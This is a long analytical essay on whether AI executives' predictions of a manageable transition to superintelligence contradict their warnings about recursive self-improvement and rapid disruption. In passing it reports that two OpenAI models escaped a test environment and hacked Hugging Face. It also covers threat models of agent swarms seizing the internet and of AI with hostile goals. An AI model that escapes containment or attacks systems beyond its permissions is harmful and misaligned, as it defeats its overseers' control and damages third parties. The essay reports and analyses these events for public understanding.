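# AI leaders' predictions of a gradual transition and their warnings of rapid disruption

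## The two kinds of statement and what would make them contradict each other

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2025 he published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay in which he predicted that AI far smarter than people was close and that living through its arrival would probably feel "impressive but manageable". Two years earlier he had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

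Other heads of AI companies have also forecast both cures and abundance, and heavy losses of office jobs and machines that build their own successors. Somebody may be confused or insincere, but the statements alone don't settle that. The answer depends largely on who said what, about which years, and with how much confidence.

### The speakers

Most of them work for one of two companies. Those at OpenAI include Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he was concerned no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

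Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. He coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe millions of AI copies working together, each more capable than top human experts. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and is its head of policy (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). He was a journalist until 2016, when he joined OpenAI. In *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it.

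Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement, as Altman and Amodei did. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, later started the competing company xAI, and has warned about AI for years. Mustafa Suleyman signed the statement as head of the start-up Inflection AI and now runs Microsoft's AI division. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability.

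### The terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as capable as a skilled human across most intellectual work. Companies set different thresholds for it, so two speakers can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI is nearly here or years away. Altman's 2025 essay implies that something close to AGI already existed when he wrote it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. There is no single line that a system crosses on a particular day to become superintelligent. Pachocki points out that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence and that the two are not directly comparable. A system can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough ways, even if it is still worse than them in others.

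Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long it takes. Some AI theorists would call a five-year takeoff slow, though it would still be fast by the standards of a parliament or a school system.

"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. It usually means a period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technology changes very fast. Clark takes his version from the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that minds greater than ours would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater minds, at ever shorter intervals. Vinge called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with a 2005 book that put human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is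 already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, which is an unmistakable break, with Altman's, which begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal. In Kurzweil's sense of the word, a "gentle singularity" is nearly a contradiction.

Altman has not used the term "singularity" consistently. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was past the "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." By December, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he was saying that it was about to begin. Taken literally, he moved the singularity from the present back to the future in under five months. Musk also declared in July that it had begun. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it had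 not, because AI would first have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These people are using different criteria, so a claim that the singularity has begun is not very informative unless the speaker explains what would show that it hasn't.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. It comes in degrees, which causes much confusion. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. They write that Anthropic is not there yet, but the company does have a partial form. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. OpenAI has published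 a comparable figure. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's AI agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do. In 2025, Altman had already described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of the process. So one person can say that self-improvement has begun and another that it has not, even when they are describing the same facts, because only the first counts partial forms.

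### When two predictions conflict

A forecast of calm and a forecast of upheaval contradict each other only if they concern the same quantity, period, people and conditions. The speaker's degrees of confidence in the two must also be incompatible.

A prediction of gradual change and a warning of rapid disruption may be about different quantities. How life feels, what AI can do and how many people have jobs can change at different speeds. Altman's "manageable" is a prediction about how life will feel. In the same essay he writes that technological progress will keep accelerating and that people can adapt to almost anything, and he plainly sees no tension between the two.

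Predictions about different periods also need not contradict each other. Pachocki wants most attention to go to the next few years, whereas Altman's essay describes how the gradual changes will look a few decades from now, when they "will have amounted to something big". Both descriptions would fit five rough years within fifty smooth ones. But this only partly reconciles the two men, because Altman was also predicting what it would be like to live through the change, and that includes the rough years.

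Whether the statements contradict each other also depends on whose experience the speaker has in mind. Altman concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will go. If he is right about that and also right that the transition will feel manageable, the second prediction is probably true for most people but not for many of those whose occupation has disappeared.

A prediction that things will go well if a condition is met is consistent with a warning that they will go badly if it isn't. Much of what the AI companies' leaders say is conditional in this way, but people quoting them tend to drop the condition. Pachocki forecasts further large jumps in capability if AI development continues along its current path. Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures, each with different consequences: the trend stalls, AI does most of the research under human direction, or AI builds its successors unaided.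 Altman's case is harder to read. The first step on his suggested path forward is solving the alignment problem, meaning that developers would learn to make AI systems act reliably on what people want over the long term. But the sentence in which he predicts a manageable experience has no "if" in it. How far that prediction conflicts with the warning he signed depends largely on whether he meant it to be conditional on solving alignment.

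Confidence is the last of the five. A couple can expect their house to be standing in ten years and still insure it against fire without contradicting themselves. But when two outcomes exclude each other, the probabilities a person gives them cannot add up to more than 100%. Someone who thinks a safe and manageable transition is 80% likely can put the chance of extinction anywhere up to 20%, but someone who puts both at 60% has made a mistake. Altman wrote "probably", and the signers of the 2023 statement gave no number, so a wide range of probabilities would be consistent with both statements.

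News reports tend to leave less room for both kinds of statement to be true. Pachocki wrote of "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress "could be sustained" into recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI doing a growing share of its own development. According to the summary that accompanied Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), it will not be long until the systems can improve themselves without human intervention. The summary turns a possibility into a forecast and a growing share of the work into all of it, so comparing it with a milder statement from Altman suggests a sharper conflict than the two men's own words do.

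This may be too generous to the speakers. A defender can reconcile almost any two statements by finding some difference in the quantity or period they describe, especially when one uses a word as vague as "manageable". The difference should therefore come from what the speaker wrote, or from its plain context, and not from a sympathetic reader afterwards. And if "manageable" turns out to cover only people who keep their jobs, and only the years before anything goes badly wrong, the prediction is consistent with the warnings but offers much less comfort than it seemed to.

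### One speaker or two

Altman is the main source of the gradual-transition claim, the prediction that people living through the arrival of superintelligence will find it continuous and manageable. Amodei has not made the claim in that form. Contrasting Altman's reassurance with Amodei's warning therefore shows that the two disagree, but not that either contradicts himself.

The distinction is easy to miss when a statement is attributed to a group. The subtitle of *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) attributes to "the people building AI" a fear that progress will soon accelerate violently. Many of them do fear it, but members of such a loosely defined group can disagree with each other without any of them contradicting themselves. The same is true within a company. Pachocki and Altman both work for OpenAI, and Pachocki's worry that no one is prepared is in tension with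 Altman's essay, but the worry is Pachocki's own, and he published it fifteen months after the essay.

Both chief executives have called for restraints on AI, so they do not divide neatly into one who reassures and one who warns. On 30 November 2026, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amodei asked for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day.

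Clark's statements are a better test of the five conditions, because he put his name to both and they are only four months apart. In June 2026 he and Favaro wrote that bottlenecks would still determine how fast change feels to most people, even if AI research ran at the speed of computers. AI cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, and it cannot bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. In October Clark told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun and that the acceleration of science would feel "confusing and disorienting". The June statement is about how quickly change reaches daily life, and the October one is about how well people will make sense of it. Change can reach people slowly and still confuse them, so Clark has not contradicted himself. His October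 statement comes closer to contradicting Altman, since both men are describing how the change will feel, but people who feel disoriented usually still cope.

When one person has both reassured and warned, the statements may be compatible, or the speaker may have changed his mind between them. He may also have stressed different parts of his view to different audiences, without necessarily saying anything false. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, but each leaves different evidence.

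The two messages are easiest to believe compatible when they appear in the same document. Altman forecasts both a manageable transition and the loss of whole classes of jobs within a few pages, so neither the passing of time nor a change of audience can explain why he says both. If a leader has changed his mind, the dates of his statements should show it, and ideally he will have retracted the earlier claim. Suleyman has made something like a retraction. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) describes him reversing an earlier claim about white-collar work. Altman's record fits a change of mind less well. He warned in 2023 and reassured in 2025, said in July 2026 that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive", and in November asked for limits on it. He would have to have changed his mind twice, the second time within about four months.

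Emphasis is the hardest of the three to establish, because the speaker must have given different listeners different messages at about the same time, and speakers seldom admit to doing this. Clark, however, told his newsletter's readers that he had devoted the Bangkok speech mainly to how humanity could share in AI's benefits and would say more about the risks in later issues.

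## The case that the transition will feel manageable

In late 2024, well before he wrote *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman was saying that AGI would come with "surprisingly little" change to society, and that the disruption would take longer because society has inertia. He has repeated the prediction in two essays and several interviews since, with varying wording and confidence.

### Altman's forecasts in order

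In February 2025 Sam Altman published *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI. He wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying those resources by the same factor. He also wrote that the price of using AI of a given level falls about tenfold a year, and that the value to society of each further gain rises faster than exponentially. He asked readers to imagine a software agent that, with plenty of supervision, could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does on tasks of up to a couple of days. He then asked them to imagine a million of these agents, and similar agents in every other field of office work.

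Altman compared AI with the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy while most people gave it no thought. "The world will not change all at once; it never does," he wrote. He expected people to spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024, although the long-term changes to society and the economy would be "huge". He also said OpenAI helps make the change gradual by releasing products early and often, so that society and the technology have time to adjust to each other.

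*The Gentle Singularity* followed in June. Fortune (2025) took the title as a sign that Altman was siding with those who expect a slow takeoff, or at least a "slowish" one.

He put the claim most strongly that October, in an interview with the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He said AGI would come and "go whooshing by", and the world would change far less than one would think it should. When Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, suggested that it wouldn't be the singularity, Altman agreed. He said people and societies had turned out to be much more adaptable than he and others had thought, and the change would be "more continuous". Asked next about safety, he said he still expected "some really strange or scary moments" and "some really bad stuff", as with earlier technologies, but that society would develop guardrails.

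Sam Altman's remark in July 2026 that the singularity had begun comes from Ti Morse's *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he said this was the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The remarks reported in the press are about how good the outcome will be, though people sometimes cite the podcast as a restatement of the gradual-transition claim. A "hugely positive" change can still be rough to live through, so predicting one is different from predicting a manageable transition.

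By December 2026 Altman sounded less sure. On Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, in a passage that Stanciuc reproduced, he asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?", a question he had answered in his June 2025 essay. He said he did not have high confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. In the edited Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he still expects the change to feel more like the Renaissance than the Industrial Revolution, but he makes this conditional on all going well, whereas the essay had said "probably".

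Other executives have used the same vocabulary without making the same claim. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) reported that Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, and that he expected AI to bring a change a hundred times greater than the Industrial Revolution. His remark is about how far along we are and how large the change will be, not how it will feel, although the image of foothills suggests a climb with no sudden break. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the idea of a singularity as speculation, so he had no need to predict a gentle one.

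### How the essay holds both predictions

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes, "In the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different." Two sentences later, he says that in other "still-very-important" ways they are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. Read strictly, the reassuring claim is the weaker of the two, because he says only that sameness "may" happen but calls upheaval "likely".

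The essay also describes two ways progress could become much faster. The first is using AI to speed up AI research, which Altman calls a "larval version" of self-improvement. If researchers can do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he writes, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". The second is using robots to build more robots. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots the old way, but those robots could then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centers. Altman says, in almost the same words, that this too would change the rate of progress.

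Altman reconciles gradual change with rapid disruption partly by applying them to different parts of life. He expects families, games and creative work to stay as they are while science, industry and the job market are transformed. Whole classes of jobs will go, but he expects new wealth to help make up for this, because the world will be getting richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. If the money comes slowly, or goes to a few companies first, people will lose their occupations some years before anybody can pay for those policies. Altman also doesn't expect a new social contract "all at once", and he doesn't name the policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it tactically sensible not to name them, since anyone who proposes a painful trade-off before it is forced on people invites attack.

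The predictions of a gradual transition and the warnings of rapid disruption also differ in viewpoint. An exponential curve looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back, so years that seem alarming in a forecast can seem ordinary in memory. (Whether the curve stays smooth once AI does much of the research is a separate question.) Altman adds that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything" and that expectations will rise as quickly as capabilities.

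The essay's case for a gentle transition rests almost entirely on how people respond. Altman sets no limit on how fast the technology moves. He expects "plenty of mistakes" and some things that "go really wrong", but he also expects society to learn and recover. "Manageable" in this sense is compatible with serious harm, as long as society can recover from it. The essay ends with the wish that humanity will pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully", which suggests Altman wasn't certain that it would.

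The strongest version of the case is that AI's abilities grow very fast but reach daily life through products, employers and habits that change more slowly. People get used to each new ability before the next one arrives, and the things they care about most depend little on who or what does the work. So the world never becomes unrecognizable overnight, even though someone from 2020 would not recognize the world of 2040. Altman supports this with a claim about human psychology, a claim about what people value and an appeal to the recent past, any of which could fail even if the others hold.

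### Getting used to wonders

Altman observes in the essay that people were amazed AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon were asking when it would write a beautiful novel. Their expectations rose just as fast from medical diagnoses to cures and from small programs to whole companies. His favorite example in the October 2025 interview was the Turing test. In its popular version, a machine passes if people chatting with it cannot tell it from a person. Passing had seemed impossibly far off for decades, but when AI did it, he said, the world "freaked out" for a week or two and then carried on.

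This fairly describes what happened several times in a row. Mowshowitz disputes the explanation in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, his reply to the essay. He argues that people are "used to" AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it. They pick up a few easy uses, take those for granted and don't notice how much else they could do with it. He follows AI for a living, and even he had not found time to work out everything the latest models could do for him.

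Altman made a similar point to a16z in October, calling the gap between what the models can do and what people do with them "immense". He said that most people judge AI by ChatGPT, that programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, think those people have no idea what is going on, and that a few scientists think the same of the programmers.

The gap partly helps Altman's case, because if people and companies are slow to use existing AI, change will reach them slowly. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he admitted to having underestimated this inertia. But the gap weakens the argument that people get used to AI, since those who have barely used it haven't shown that they can adapt to it. The gap may also close quickly, for example if AI agents begin to do work without people having to learn how to assign it. And OpenAI's policy of early release can accustom people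 only to the models it releases. In December Altman said that OpenAI's latest internal models, which the public had not used, had convinced him that most human intuitions about the limits of AI were wrong.

A second difficulty is that habituation only reduces surprise. A worker can get used to a machine that does his job long before he finds another job. Altman's essay cites the change in work after the Industrial Revolution as evidence that people "assimilate new tools quickly". But in the December interview he said that factory shifts and repetitive labor may have made life feel less human to those who lived through them, whatever wealth they produced. That concession is damaging because the gradual-transition claim is about how people experience the change, and an adjustment that looks quick in retrospect may have taken up most of a weaver's working life.

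Adaptation also takes time, and fast AI progress reduces the time available. Altman said in December that machines develop on machine time while people can only live on human time, and he called this mismatch the core of the problem. Horowitz gave him the example of today's encryption, much of which is secure only because nobody has found a way to break it. Engineers can manage the switch to something stronger if they have enough time, but a calm and adaptable public doesn't speed up their work. If AI breaks the old systems before they finish, the consequences will be serious.

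Altman also said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and people in 2020 could roughly predict 2025, but that he now couldn't say anything confident about 2029. In 凤凰网's transcript, he calls this strange sense of time stronger than any concrete change in life so far. He isn't typical, since he sees unreleased models every week and thinks about little else. But the rest of the public will reach his position later if the models keep spreading, and he doesn't seem to have got used to it.

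Mowshowitz's most basic objection is to the word "anything". He writes that people cannot adapt to some events, like decapitation, because the events kill them. Others take away the resources that people need to live, or set them against a competitor so much more capable that no adjustment helps. History cannot show that people adapt to such events, because only the people who adapted were left to write it. None of this refutes Altman's observation that amazement fades quickly, and it probably will keep fading. But that makes the arrival of superintelligence less impressive to live through and does not by itself make it more manageable.

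### Families, games and lakes

The essay predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that this is a low bar, since people did all of these things in 1000 BCE and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. In his view, it comes close to predicting only that people will be alive in the 2030s.

Altman had used a very similar list four months earlier in *Three Observations*, where love, families and hiking illustrated how little life would change "in the short run", between 2024 and 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he uses the same sort of list to describe the 2030s. The prediction was safe over one year, but over ten or fifteen years in which superintelligence arrives, it must be either much bolder or much weaker. It is presumably weaker, since he also expects the decade to be wildly different in other ways.

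Altman gives a better version of the argument a few paragraphs later. People are "hard-wired" to care about what other people think and do, he writes, and they don't care very much about machines. If so, people may still enjoy doing things that machines do better. Chess is the obvious test, though Mowshowitz uses it to support the opposite case. At first people beat the programs. Then the programs beat people, though for a while a person and a program together could beat a program alone. After that the person added nothing. Mowshowitz thinks the same sequence is under way in many fields, including medical diagnosis. Yet people still play chess, because they want a game between two humans.

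Altman and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how much of life resembles chess, which people still value as a human activity even though machines play it better. Altman hopes that the jobs of the far future will look fake to us but feel important to the people doing them, just as many of our jobs might look fake to a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago. Mowshowitz answers that earlier inventions were tools, which left people as the most capable agents, whereas superintelligence would do the new jobs too, except those that only count if a human does them. Friendship, sport and perhaps teaching small children are plausible exceptions, but accounting is not.

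Even the exceptions depend on the rest of the economy, since a person who loses an income may be unable to feed the family he still loves. The argument gives good reason to think that most of what people value would still be worth having after superintelligence. It doesn't show that people would keep the money, safety and political power that let them enjoy it, all of which a disruptive transition would threaten.

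### Five ordinary years

Altman makes the third argument in a single parenthesis, asking readers to compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years were actually like. He opens the essay with the same thought, that humanity is close to superintelligence and so far things are "much less weird" than they ought to be.

Mowshowitz replies that the world would look weird once superintelligence is built, not when people are merely close to building it. Everyone agreed in June 2025 that it did not exist yet, so the lack of weirdness could just as well be the "calm before the storm".

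A forecaster in 2020 who expected AI to change life gradually throughout would have predicted a fairly ordinary 2025. So would one who expected little to happen until AI could do research better than people, and a great deal to happen soon afterwards. The ordinary 2025 that followed therefore gave no one a reason to prefer one view to the other. The quiet years count only against the view that chatbots and coding agents would themselves turn society upside down.

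Altman's best reply is that many people, if told in 2020 what AI would be able to do in 2025, would have imagined a much stranger world than the one that arrived. They would have overestimated how quickly those abilities would change daily life. People who now use the same intuition to picture life with superintelligence have some reason to distrust it. Superintelligence also has no sharp threshold, which helps Altman's case. If the approach is gradual, each year is some guide to the next, even if 2025 is a poor guide to 2035.

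Altman forecast that systems capable of "novel insights" would probably appear in 2026, and they did. By his account, almost no AI researcher or mathematician expected at the start of the year how much mathematics the models would do by the end of it. Yet the strangeness he reported in December came mainly from a feeling about time and less from concrete changes in how he lived, which is roughly what a gradualist would expect.

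The attack on Hugging Face happened in the same months. OpenAI was still able to shut the models down, as the analyst Brian Jackson pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The episode was manageable because people could still overrule the models, but whether they could overrule a superintelligence is disputed. People have had this control in every calm year so far, so those years are a weak guide to years in which they might not have it.

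Altman accepts this reasoning when he discusses danger. He said in October 2025 that although AI had not yet produced "a really scary giant risk", that did not mean it never would. A catastrophe would also disrupt daily life, so a quiet past seems to be poor evidence that daily life will stay calm.

The five ordinary years since 2020 give a real but modest reason to expect that social change will lag behind AI's capabilities for as long as people decide how to use it. They offer very little evidence about the period after that, which Altman's prediction also covers. Mowshowitz is no better placed to describe that period. He expects the singularity to go past with a "whoosh" and leave people with nothing to manage, while Altman uses nearly the same word for an event he expects people will hardly notice, and the years so far cannot show which of them is right.

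## The case that change will be abrupt: self-improving AI and a "country of geniuses"

The case for an abrupt transition, like Altman's case for a gentle one, assumes no limit on how fast AI improves. Once an AI system can do research as well as a good scientist, its owner can run millions of copies that work on building a better system. Amodei, Clark and Pachocki have each set out part of this argument, with different dates and degrees of worry.

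### Millions of copies

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he uses it mainly as a promise. He wrote that some people took him for a pessimist because he talked about risks, and that he wanted to describe what the world could gain if everything went right. The phrase sums up his definition of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

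By this definition, the AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it can spend days or weeks on a task, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. The computers used to train the model can then run millions of copies. Amodei based that number on the size of the computer clusters that companies were expected to have by about 2027. Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or with the others.

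The arrival is sudden because a trained model can be copied. A real country needs a couple of decades to raise and educate one more physicist. Training a model is also slow and expensive, but it only has to be done once. Even if ability rises smoothly from one model to the next, the number of workers at a new level can go from none to millions in the time it takes to start the software. Altman had imagined a million AI engineers in *Three Observations* and drew a much calmer conclusion, but his engineers had only a few years' experience and needed plenty of supervision.

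Amodei rejected the idea of a singularity in which the "country of geniuses" transforms the world in seconds or days. He also rejected the opposite idea, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He asked, as economists do, how much one more unit of something helps when everything else stays the same. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and a science short of data may gain little from more geniuses.

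Amodei listed five things that could hold the geniuses back. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. The second is missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their theories. Third, some systems are so chaotic that even a much greater intelligence couldn't predict them much further ahead than people can now. Fourth, laws, habits and governments hold up inventions that work, such as nuclear power and elevators. The fifth is the laws of physics. Amodei thought intelligence would gradually find ways around many of these obstacles, for instance by inventing a laboratory test to replace a slow animal experiment, but not around the laws of physics.

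His best-known estimate, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, comes from weighing these limits against the number of geniuses. He argued that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He was open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of a hundred years in one, because he thought experiments would take time that nobody could shorten, while a great deal of work could go on in parallel. He therefore expected a limit on the speed of change, but a century of medical progress in under a decade would still be abrupt.

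Most of Amodei's limits would slow a country of geniuses less if it worked on its own successor than if it worked in other fields. Experiments in AI research are usually programs running on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for mice to age or regulators to respond, though they can still run short of chips and data.

### The same country as a threat

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word and asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million people appears around 2027. Each of these imagined people is far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and can think ten times as fast as we do.

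The adviser's first worry is that the country may have hostile aims of its own. If it simply obeys orders, terrorists may find a way to direct it, or a dictator or a company may use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment by being so good at everything, and its inventions might destabilize the world by arriving so fast. Amodei thought a competent official would probably call the country the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Fortune (2026) noted that he didn't say which threat from a century ago he had in mind.

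Amodei's description of the country had hardly changed since 2024. In the first essay he had set aside the possibility that AI's goals might differ from people's, and in the second he took it up. The numbers, speed and independence that could bring quick cures would also make a hostile country very hard to resist. The two essays are consistent, because the first describes a world that has dealt with the risks and the second describes getting there. Amodei also wrote in the second that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, which others tend to leave out when they quote the warning.

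Amodei's thought experiment makes the change more sudden than his own account of AI progress does. The imaginary country appears without warning, but elsewhere in the essay he describes a smooth rise in AI's abilities over a decade. A real adviser would therefore have seen several smaller, less capable versions first. How fast the country would think is also uncertain, since he says both that AI can run hundreds of times faster than people and that the country takes ten mental actions to our one. He thought there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few.

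The security version has one great advantage over the medical one because it doesn't depend on anyone adopting AI. Altman expects society's inertia to slow the change down. A hospital may take ten years to decide whether to buy an AI system, but agents can break into its network without waiting for that decision. In September, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared a similar swarm of agents could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

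### How AI builds better AI

The idea of an AI that improves itself is older than the companies now attempting it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The explosion is less certain than Good claimed, because a better machine might take longer to design than the one before. Good also started with a machine that already surpassed everyone, whereas the loop in today's laboratories starts with much less capable AI, which does some of the tasks while people do the rest.

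One turn of the loop typically starts with a researcher's idea for improving a model, such as a change in how it learns. Somebody writes the code, prepares the data and designs a test to show whether the change helps. The team runs a small experiment, looks for bugs and studies the results. If the change works, they try it on a larger scale and eventually use it to train the company's next main model. That model then helps with the next turn, and progress speeds up if the model makes that turn quicker or finds bigger improvements.

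AI now does much of the middle of this process. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two to three days. At OpenAI, agents monitor training runs and repair the systems that experiments run on. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams there set up for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them.

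People still make the larger decisions, such as when to give up on an approach. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on its own laboratory, sorts its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. This could understate the agents' part in decisions, because an important decision, such as ending a project, can take very few tokens. But OpenAI separately confirms that people set its research priorities.

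For "full" recursive self-improvement, AI would have to take over these decisions as well. It would choose a research direction, decide which experiments were worth the computing power, and then train and test its successor without anyone stepping in. Clark described it to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as being able to tell a system, "Make a better version of yourself," and having it do so on its own. The system would also need many chips. Favaro and Clark expect that once AI does all the research, the pace of progress will depend largely on the supply of computing power.

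Nobody knows whether today's methods can give AI the necessary judgment, though Anthropic has tried to measure it. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. In November 2025 the company's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time. In all of these cases, though, the human could have done better. In 127 others, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

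In a second experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents more freedom and asked them whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much they could close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

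Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI may not need much inspiration to improve itself. He says researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive only every few years. Clark quotes Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and he thinks AI can already supply much of the perspiration.

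This is a good argument that AI will keep speeding up AI research, but a weaker one for full self-improvement, because if only people can supply the last 1%, they will limit how fast the research goes. In May 2026 Clark saw only hints that AI could be inventive. One came from mathematicians who used an AI system on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought interesting. The hints are stronger now, if Altman is right that AI did far more mathematics in 2026 than almost anyone had expected. Clark also warned that mathematics may be a special case, unusually well suited to AI.

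### What the companies have measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark write that this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

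Anthropic has also surveyed 130 people in its research teams. In March 2026, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions in a survey from Anthropic's February risk report. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

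Anthropic runs a more objective test whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task stays the same, so the results are comparable across models. They don't show that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.

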